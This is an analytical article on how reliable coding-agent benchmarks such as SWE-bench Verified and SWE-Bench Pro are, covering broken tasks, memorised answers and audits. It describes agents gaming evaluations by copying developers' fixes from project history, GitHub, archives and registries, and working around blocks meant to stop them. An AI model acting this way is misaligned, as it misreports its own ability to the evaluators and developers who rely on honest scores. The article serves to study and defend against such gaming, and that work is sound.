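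For models released since the METR study, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change. A change that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same for now, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line will go to a different place from the rest.

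Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the 100 hardest FrontierCode tasks in June 2026, at 34.3%. By September, Anthropic reported 54.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on a revised version of the benchmark, according to CodeSOTA (2026). Because the benchmark changed, the higher score is only weak evidence that agents have got better at writing mergeable code. FrontierCode also uses an LLM to judge style, so it doesn't replace a new round of reviews by maintainers.

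### Agents had no chance to revise

The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor whose pull request is rejected usually reads the comments, fixes the problems and resubmits. METR acknowledges this limitation and doesn't claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers. It expects better instructions alone to remove many of the quality complaints.

The comparison favors the human patches. All 47 were the versions that projects finally merged, so they already included any revisions reviewers had asked for, while the agents' patches were first submissions. The study didn't compare agents' and people's first drafts, so the 55% doesn't mean that agents are about half as good as people at writing them.

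Even if agents can correct their patches after review, a 60% score doesn't mean "60% of bugs fixed and ready to merge", because somebody has to spend time finding the faults first. In the 2025 comparison, METR's researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job. A buyer would learn more from a study that let agents respond to review, and counted the maintainers' minutes until each patch was fit to merge, than from either the test score or the one-shot merge rate.

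### What happens to agents' code at work

In companies, people revise what agents write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier rate. Part of that rise came from other changes across the company. The paper compared developers with their own past output and with colleagues in the same month, and put the gain associated with AI at 1.46 times.

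The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. The 85% merge rate is far above the 38% in METR's study, but the two are compatible because employees choose which jobs to give an agent, can discard bad drafts before anyone else sees them, and can revise after review.

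The company's reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality if fewer pull requests are being checked. The revert figures are more reassuring, but they miss bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Open-source projects are no stricter about review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone else.

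Merged code also has to reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. In four app stores, new apps became more common, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase.

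Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop-off to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Elasticity here measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and zero would mean not at all. For a single stage that gives the two equal weight, this implies

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

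If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24 times its old level. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26 times.

A shortfall of this kind would appear even if every patch deserved merging, so we can't use the gap between 180% and 30% to measure how far SWE-bench scores overstate the quality of agents' code. But the gap does mean that a buyer who knew an agent's true merge rate still couldn't work out how much more software the agent would help ship.

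## What audits found in the tasks of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

METR's maintainers reviewed agents' patches but not the tasks themselves, which can also be faulty, for example when the tests require something that isn't in the instructions. In 2026 OpenAI audited two leading benchmarks for coding agents and ended up recommending neither. On SWE-bench Verified, it found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. On SWE-Bench Pro, which it had suggested as the replacement, it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. Most of these flaws cause correct work to fail, which by itself lowers scores.

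### How a merged change becomes a task

Both benchmarks build their tasks from merged code changes and grade agents with the developers' own tests. The person who reports a bug usually doesn't know what the fix will look like, but the developer who fixes it writes the tests knowing exactly how the new code works. This is harmless within the project, where developers only need the tests to check that this one change works and that nobody breaks it later. But the benchmarks need the same tests to grade every other fix that a programmer might reasonably write.

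OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a test that is too strict for grading agents. A scikit-learn user reported that a function ignored an option called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. After a discussion the agent never sees, the developers decided to phase out the option, and their test requires a warning with one exact wording. An agent fails if it makes the option work or words the warning differently.

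Tests can also be too weak. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function must handle missing data in either of its two inputs. The developers' test only uses data with gaps in both inputs at once. One agent's patch passed this test but crashed when only one input had a gap. The developers' own fix handled every case, so they had no need to test the cases separately.

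SWE-Bench Pro, from Scale AI, has bigger tasks and relies more on human writers. To build it, Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) took pairs of consecutive commits and separated the tests from the rest of the change. People wrote a new problem statement for each task because commit messages are often incomplete. They also added a list of requirements based on what the tests check and, where needed, the names of the functions the tests call. Reviewers then dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in about four files.

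Without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but some of it probably comes from the agent losing useful information about what to build. Either way, a score on SWE-Bench Pro depends heavily on how well the instructions convey what the tests require.

### What the 2024 screening looked for

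The original SWE-bench had 2,294 tasks, many of them unfair. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task. The reviewers rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped every task that any reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either scale or flagged for another major problem, which removed 68.3% of those reviewed. It picked the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so.

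GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The reviewers had a rating scale for tests that were too strict, but only a free-text box for tests that were easy to game. The screening was therefore much better suited to finding false fails than false passes.

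### The 138 problems that o3 often failed

By February 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the agents or the tasks. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that staff ran the model o3 on every task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

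About 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%) had tests that enforced details of one implementation. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the instructions. A working fix without a function of that name fails before the tests start. Another 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests for features missing from the task description. For example, one change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task description covers only one. Seven tasks had other problems.

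OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 59.4% of the audited set and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. We can't apply the 59.4% to all 500 tasks because OpenAI chose to audit the ones most likely to have unfair tests. The 16.4% is closer to a minimum. o3 consistently passed the other 362 tasks, so their tests can be passed, but some may be too weak, and an audit of failures is unlikely to find those. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

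METR's study found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 bugs. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, but METR checked whether particular rejected patches were good, while OpenAI checked whether the tests would reject good patches. A test can be unfair even if the patch it rejected was wrong. METR's 27 bugs also came from only three projects, and OpenAI concentrated on the tasks that were hardest for a strong model.

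### What the models remembered

OpenAI also abandoned Verified because of contamination. It first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that such a parameter might have been added in version 4.1 of the web framework Django.

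To search more widely for memorized material, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It gave GPT-5 the task, the reference solution and the tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts. One LLM judge rated how much task-specific information the responses contained, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. Staff then read the strongest examples.

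All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given a fragment of a description, GPT-5.2 wrote the condition the developers had added to Django's login code. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed lines word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for validating usernames, with line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, but doesn't say how much more likely. The "edit_only" case is also ambiguous, because a human expert on Django might know the same release notes.

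The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the top score had gained in the preceding six months. Some passes on these tasks may be lucky guesses, and there is no evidence that they produced that gain. But unfair tests and contamination are worse together than either is alone, because a test that requires an unstated name favours a model that has memorised the name over one that can only fix the bug.

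OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probing had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

### Adding stronger tests

To look for false passes, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for Verified, ran them on the reference solutions and the agents' patches, and reviewed every discrepancy by hand. They found 26 tasks whose original tests were too weak. Of the 584 patches that had passed these tasks, 92 were wrong. They also repaired the software that reads results from the test logs, which had been treating other messages as test names. The repair exposed 79 wrong passes.

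Together, the corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard, or 24%, although they lowered scores by less than one percentage point on average. They removed 169 passes, an average of fewer than four per agent. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and its closest rival, devlo, from 54.2% to 53.6%, which left them tied for first place. Many agents' scores were too close for the benchmark to rank them reliably. Part of the effect came from repairing the log reader, so stronger tests don't account for all of it.

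Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches to see if they would pass the tests. It succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from Verified. Across 134 leaderboard submissions, agents scored about 14 points higher on these tasks than on the other 35, after adjustment for human-rated difficulty. Rajan reports a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way, which is too narrow because all 134 submissions are compared on the same 49 tasks. If the 14 tasks are easier in some way that the ratings missed, adding more agents won't correct the error.

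Machine-written tests also need checking. When Rajan used a language model to write tests that would reject the incorrect patches, 65 of 105 failed on the reference solution. Several asserted the opposite of what the code was supposed to do, yet an LLM judge had approved them. Running every new test on the reference solution catches such mistakes, though it doesn't show that the instructions require the behaviour being tested.

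*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a check for patches that pass a benchmark's tests but violate the task's instructions. For every passing run, an agent looks for requirements in the instructions that the patch may violate and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and another agent confirms that the instructions call for the behaviour it tests. The check rejected 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passing runs on Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. This lowered the model's score from 80.5% to 74.4% on Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on Pro.

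These percentages depend on how strict the judge is, since it can reject a patch for one missed edge case. Pro's longer instructions give an agent more requirements to miss, which may explain part of the difference. The results still show that OpenAI's audit of Verified, which started from failures, covered only one kind of error.

### How OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro

On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined all 731 tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

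Investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then studied each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code and run the tests, which helped them separate real gaps in the instructions from ambiguities that a programmer could resolve by reading nearby code. A researcher read the summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

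In parallel, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis, and OpenAI escalated disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's "about 30%" lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both would miss any faults in those tasks.

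The audit distinguished four kinds of defect. Three of them mostly produce false fails:

- An overly strict test enforces details of one implementation, as with "get_annotation".
- An underspecified prompt leaves out something that the tests require and that the agent could not reasonably infer. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the tests expect an application to appear as "Sample", but the instructions don't say to remove the ".app" at the end of the name.
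- A misleading prompt contradicts the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two. An agent can pass only by disobeying.

Low-coverage tests, the remaining kind, produce false passes because they don't check part of the requested feature. One task asks for a cache, which stores data for faster access. The tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

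The agent-assisted review listed low test coverage as the problem in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark). For about 69 tasks (9.4%), it was the engineers' most common complaint. If each task is counted once, under its main defect, 170 tasks had other defects in the agent-assisted review and 180 did in the engineers' review. The two reviews therefore agreed closely on how many tasks treat correct work unfairly, and differed mainly on how many are too lenient.

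In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, but didn't name a replacement.

### Why estimates range from 14% to 66%

Several other groups have counted faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro or measured its grading errors. An independent auditor reviewed the whole public set and concluded that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a September 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues, repaired 102 tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excluded 113 tasks based on evidence published by OpenAI and another auditor.

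Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured errors per attempt, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired or removed 480 tasks.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
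|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-assisted review | Flagged tasks with any of the four defects | 200 tasks (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Flagged tasks with any of the four defects | 249 tasks (34.1%) |
| Independent audit | Tasks that ambiguity or narrow tests make unsolvable | 15–24% of tasks |
| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | Tasks repaired after public reports and outside audits | 102 tasks (14.0%) |
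| *One to More, More to One* | Tasks excluded on published evidence | 113 tasks (15.5%) |
| Datacurve | Errors on attempts at 30 random tasks | 24% of correct attempts rejected, 8.5% of wrong ones accepted |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed for any reason | 480 tasks (65.7%) |

The estimates of 14% and 15.5% are low partly because they start from faults that people had already reported, so they are closer to minimums. Both also drew on the findings of OpenAI's audit, so they aren't independent of it. The 15–24% figure covers the whole set but leaves out tests that are too weak.

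The 66% figure is based on a much broader definition. For 247 of the 480 tasks, the main defect was in the grading software or the environment. Many of those repairs only made the harness run the few tests it needed instead of a project's whole test suite, and may rarely have changed a verdict. Another 21 tasks had miscellaneous edits or removals. Excluding these two groups leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, which is almost exactly OpenAI's estimate. Of these, 156 (21% of the benchmark) had tests that required something unstated or contradicted the instructions, 34 (4.7%) had tests that were too weak, and 22 had instructions that gave away too much of the solution. The size of the problem seems fairly well established, although the teams may not have found the same tasks.

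Datacurve's figures are harder to compare. A test that is too strict may reject some correct patches and accept others, so the share of rejected attempts can be lower than the share of faulty tasks. Datacurve used many attempts but only 30 tasks, so a handful of faulty tasks could account for most of the errors. It also relied on an LLM judge and had a competing product to promote.

Datacurve reported that the tests in DeepSWE accepted wrong solutions only 0.3% of the time, but Yao and colleagues later rejected 43.5% of passing runs on the same benchmark. The result evidently depends heavily on whether the judge asks if a patch basically solves the problem or searches for any requirement it violates.

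### Could an honest agent score 80%?

A score of 80.3% doesn't by itself show that an agent cheated, even if 30% of the tasks are broken. Honest scores would be limited to 70% only if no honest agent could pass any of the broken tasks.

Tasks with weak tests don't fit that description, because they are easier to pass than they should be. In the agent-assisted review, 72.6% of tasks were sound, 4.1% had low-coverage tests, and the other 23.3% had defects that mostly cause false fails. Suppose an agent solves every sound task and passes every weak one. If q is the share of the remaining tasks that it passes, its score is

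72.6% + 4.1% + q × 23.3%

A score of 80.3% requires q to be about 15%, or about 31% if the agent solves only 95% of the sound tasks.

An honest agent can pass some of these tasks because a strict test rejects many correct solutions but not necessarily all of them. The agent might choose the same function name as the developers because it is the obvious one. The investigator agents tried to exclude cases that a programmer could settle by reading the project's code, so we shouldn't expect this to happen often. Dan and colleagues provide some evidence on how often it does, from 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repair, 18 of the tasks had not been solved by any of their agent setups, and each of the other nine had been solved by at least one. Any single agent would have passed fewer than nine, and some of those passes may have come from memory.

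An agent could therefore score 80.3% without cheating, but it would have to be very strong and somewhat lucky. The arithmetic alone can't establish cheating, but it is a good reason to read the trajectories, some of which showed agents looking up the fix during the run.

Results on the repaired benchmark also show that agents don't need to look up answers to score highly. SWE-Bench Pro V2 has 642 tasks, and its harness blocks the internet and grades each patch in a fresh container. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them. In the vuls task, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared succeeded once the instructions said to remove ".app". Repairs to the grader helped too. On the original benchmark, Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, had failed 44 runs because they edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change, and the grader couldn't apply its own version. (The maintainers of Terminal-Bench,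 a benchmark of command-line tasks, used a similar agent-assisted audit to repair theirs, as *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes.)

The 99.4% doesn't mean that nearly all of the agent's patches are correct. The engineers removed 33 tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests of one more. Yao and colleagues rejected far more passes on the original version than we would expect from 34 weak tasks, so the revised benchmark probably still accepts some incorrect patches. Blocking the internet also doesn't stop models from using memorized solutions, since the public projects and their fixes are older than the models.

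### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI audited benchmarks that rank its models against competitors', and it stood to gain from the retirement of SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis. The firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE in the index in June 2026, before OpenAI published its audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

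OpenAI started its audit of Verified from tasks that its own model, o3, had failed, so it mostly looked for errors that had lowered o3's score. An audit of tasks that o3 passed would have been more likely to find errors that raised the score. Starting from failed tasks was a sensible way to investigate why progress had stalled, but we can't tell from it whether scores on Verified are too high or too low overall.

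The main finding about Pro is still credible. OpenAI had publicly recommended the benchmark only five months earlier, so the retraction was embarrassing. More importantly, Scale AI had a strong incentive to defend its own benchmark, yet its staff helped repair or remove nearly twice as many tasks as OpenAI's engineers had called broken. The estimate of weak tests is less certain because OpenAI's two reviews differed by a factor of more than two. To settle it, reviewers with no stake in the ranking would need to examine a random sample of passing and failing patches without knowing which model wrote them.

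## Looked-up answers on SWE-Bench Pro

Some high scores on SWE-Bench Pro include many runs in which the agent found the developers' fix and copied it, though an agent could in principle score above 80% without looking anything up. In June 2026 Cursor reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. But when Cursor blocked the main ways of finding the fix, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could apparently solve many of those tasks without looking it up.

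### How Cursor counted the lookups

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an auditing agent that Cursor built to measure how often agents look up a published fix. The auditor read 731 trajectories, as many as there are public tasks, from Opus 4.8 at its "max" effort setting. It saw the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed, so the result couldn't influence its verdict.

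In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project history in its container for the later commit and extracted the patch. The 63% is a share of successful runs only.

Some environments contained clues that a fix existed. In a task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. When it tried to reproduce the bug, the copy of jq installed in the container worked correctly because it was newer than the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page that mirrored the benchmark, including the hidden tests and the reference solution.

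Jain doesn't report how often the auditor was wrong. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer 2.5, and promotes a private benchmark called CursorBench as less exposed to this problem. But Composer 2.5's score fell further than Opus 4.8's, from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop Cursor found on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain writes that Cursor doesn't consider the higher number reliable.

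### Retrieving an answer and needing it

Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of 87.1 points, or about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score. Yet the model lost only 14 points in the sealed harness. To estimate how many of the retrieved tasks it could solve without the answer, suppose that it repeated every success it had reached without retrieval and solved none of the tasks it had failed before. Then:

successes without retrieval = 87.1 − 54.9 = 32.2 points

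retrieved tasks solved again = 73.0 − 32.2 = 40.8 points

share of retrieved tasks solved again = 40.8 ÷ 54.9 ≈ 74%

In numbers of tasks, the agent retrieved the fix for about 400 of its successes and could solve roughly 300 of those without it.

The assumptions won't hold exactly, because agents vary from run to run. If the sealed agent failed some tasks that it had earlier solved honestly, it must have solved more than 74% of the retrieved ones. If it solved some that it had earlier failed, the share is lower, but still more than half. Tasks outside the retrieved group make up 45.1 points, so even an agent that solved all of them would need another 27.9 points, or 51% of the retrieved group, to reach 73.0.

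Mistakes by the auditor would change the estimate only modestly. If the agent had really retrieved the fix in only 50% of its successes, the estimate would fall from 74% to 68%.

So 63% is a poor measure of how much the model depended on lookups. The 14.1-point drop, which is 16% of its original score, is a better estimate of the share of successes that needed the answer. The model may also have recalled the answers to some of the tasks it solved again.

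The sealed harness could also have made tasks harder to solve legitimately, by cutting off documentation and the project's earlier history. If so, the drop overstates the dependence on retrieved answers. As a rough check, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in the same harness, so sealing alone doesn't seem to lower an agent's score much. It could affect the newer model more, though, if that model makes better use of legitimate sources.

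Faulty tests may explain more of the loss. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found defects in 23.3% of the public tasks, and these defects mostly penalize correct work. An agent that copies the merged fix should usually pass even these tasks. An agent that passed every other task would still have to pass about 45% of the defective ones to reach 87.1%, but it could reach 73.0% without passing any of them. Many of the lost points could therefore come from tasks where the sealed agent repaired the bug but didn't guess an unstated detail. Comparing the lost tasks with the defective ones would show whether this happened, but *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks.

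### How much of the progress disappeared

Jain also compared the standard and sealed harnesses on SWE-bench Multilingual, with 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model and effort | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
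| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by 6.0 in the sealed one, so about 60% of the apparent improvement disappears. Composer 2.5 drops from ninth of the 18 to last.

The drop also varies with the effort setting. Opus 4.8 lost 5.2 points at "low", 3.8 at "high" and 9.1 at "max". A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to search. Jain notes that agents also tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. Another evaluator using the same models with different settings or prompts could therefore find quite different gaps.

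### Did older Claude models look up answers too?

Jain concludes that looking up answers is far more common in newer models. The score drops are weak evidence for that, because they measure how much a model's score depended on the answers, not how often it looked them up. An older model might look up many fixes for bugs it could have repaired anyway, and those lookups would not add to its score drop.

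Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each passed by looking up the answer in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, according to VentureBeat. The models listed every commit in the project's history, opened the one containing the fix and pasted the fix into their own patches.

Shi (2026), a founding engineer at Datacurve, says in the talk *DeepSWE* that Opus 4.6 tried to retrieve the fix 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 18% of the time, compared with about 1% for Gemini models and 0% for GPT models. Datacurve's original post gives the two Claude figures as shares of passing runs, which fits better with the 12%. An agent that passes half its runs and retrieves the fix in 12% of all its runs would get about a quarter of its passes from retrieval.

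If Datacurve is right about Opus 4.6, the model got a quarter of its passes from the project's history, yet its score fell by less than one point when Cursor removed that history. It may have mostly looked up fixes for problems it could have solved anyway. The two companies also used different setups, and perhaps Cursor's prompts led the model to search less. Either way, we can't infer from a small drop that a model rarely copies fixes.

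The GPT models had a clean record only on searches of project history. Poolside, which develops coding models, points to a run in which GPT-5.4 tried to look up the solution to a Terminal-Bench task. The task was to transcribe the moves from a video of the text adventure Zork, and the agent searched a speedrunning site for the player's route.

The first version of Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, also left later project history in the agent's container. Its tasks are new, so the history would contain an answer only if a project's developers had since built something similar. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that Datacurve searched the projects for such changes and found none. The revised version deletes the later history anyway, and Opus 4.8's score at "max" rose only from 58% to 59%.

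Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* makes the more serious accusation that Datacurve's testers showed a model the hidden tests before it started work. But it also says an auditor posted the withdrawn scores, so they aren't evidence of a leak in Datacurve's own runs.

### The training run that improved over a weekend

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how Poolside discovered the problem. During a training run, the SWE-Bench Pro score of the company's Laguna M.1 model rose by 20%, presumably meaning percentage points, over one weekend. It reached about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks hadn't jumped.

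The trajectories showed the agent searching the project's history. In a task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, it searched all commits for the name of the function it had to change, found the later fix and printed it in full. Somebody had reported this weakness in SWE-Bench Pro the year before. Poolside found the same weakness in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual.

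Poolside removed the later history, and its reviewers then found agents looking for the fix on GitHub, where most of these projects publish their code. One tried to download the whole Django project and search its commits. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed it to install software. The team also didn't want to stop agents from reading the source code of the libraries a project uses, as programmers often do.

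With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, the code-hosting site Bitbucket and package registries, which distribute software releases. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, an agent tried to download a release of the library and print the file it was supposed to repair. That command failed, as did some of the other attempts.

Each block removed one copy of the answer but didn't make the agent less likely to look for others. Copies of a popular open-source project are all over the web, so Adams and colleagues conclude that benchmark design alone can't solve the problem while an agent has network access. They also argue that rewarding only the outcome is no longer enough in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained with rewards for success. If copying a fix gets the same reward as working one out, the model has no incentive to work it out.

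### What each remedy leaves open

Evaluators differ in how much history they remove. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes everything after the original bug report, so the agent can still see how the code developed up to that point. Cursor's single-entry history is simpler to get right but takes away information that a programmer would normally have. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar setup, which gives the agent a fresh history and keeps the original in a hidden folder in the same container until grading. An agent that searched the whole disk might find it there.

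Network restrictions vary even more. Epoch AI allows no network access on SWE-bench Verified. CAIS blocks five GitHub addresses, which leaves open the archives and registries that Poolside's agents tried. It warns that stronger models may get around its fixes. Cursor allows only approved package registries, but a registry may carry a later release of the project under repair. The sealed score of 73.0% could therefore still reflect some retrieved fixes. Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control.

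Some tasks can't run without the internet. The Zork task, for example, requires the agent to download the video.

Instructions can reduce copying without blocking the agent's access to anything. Poolside added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompt telling the agent not to use online solutions to the task or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a version of the model that was especially prone to copying, this reduced the copying but didn't end it. The team behind Harbor, a framework for running agent evaluations, saw a much larger drop with a similar instruction on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An explicit rule also makes it fairer to penalize an agent that copies, because the agent can't have misunderstood what the task allowed.

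Terminal-Bench's leaderboard requires trajectories for every passing attempt and gives zero to any attempt in which the agent found the solution online. This discourages copying, but it can badly underestimate an agent's ability. Under the same rule, Opus 4.8 would have kept only 32.2 of its 87.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, less than half of what it scored in the sealed harness. Rerunning the tasks with the answers removed is a better way to measure ability.

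### New and private tasks

To keep agents from looking up published fixes, Datacurve commissioned 113 original tasks, often from people who maintain or contribute heavily to the projects, and doesn't submit the solutions to those projects. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's agents also work without internet access. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* describes a separate set of tasks built from startups' proprietary code. For the public tasks, Scale AI chose projects with strict open-source licences to make it less likely that models had trained on them, but the licences don't stop an agent from opening a project's web page during a run.

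Keeping code private doesn't prevent agents from looking up answers if they can still reach the repository. Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, tests them on ten substantial changes that its own engineers had already merged. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran reports an audit of 339 attempts by 38 combinations of model, harness and settings. In 49 attempts (14%), the agent retrieved the engineers' solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 of these and relied on it without copying it directly in the other 17. Some agents used GitHub's command-line tool to search the company's pull requests.

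xAI's Grok 4.5 was responsible for 20 of the 49, out of 30 attempts. Various GPT-5.6 models accounted for another 16, so OpenAI's newer models did search project history, at least in this environment. GPT-5.4 had no such attempts.

Superconductor then removed the later history, blocked GitHub and reran the affected attempts. Grok 4.5 at its highest setting, running in Cursor's harness, fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to 16th. The new logs contained no trace of the merged solutions, although two agents tried to fetch more history after finding it cut off. Ten tasks from one company can't support a general ranking of models, and Superconductor sells benchmarks of this kind. But the audit shows that a company testing agents on its own past work needs to block access to the solutions as carefully as the makers of a public benchmark need to.

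Readers also have to take scores on private tasks on trust. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside Cursor can check the CursorBench scores in the company's product announcements, and he makes the same complaint about internal benchmarks at OpenAI and Anthropic. He proposes that every published score, including those on private tests, come with a record of what the evaluator did to limit leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

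### Programmers search the web too

Programmers often look things up, so a test without internet access could underrate an agent that is good at finding documentation. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow access to the web and the project's history, because using them well is part of a programmer's job.

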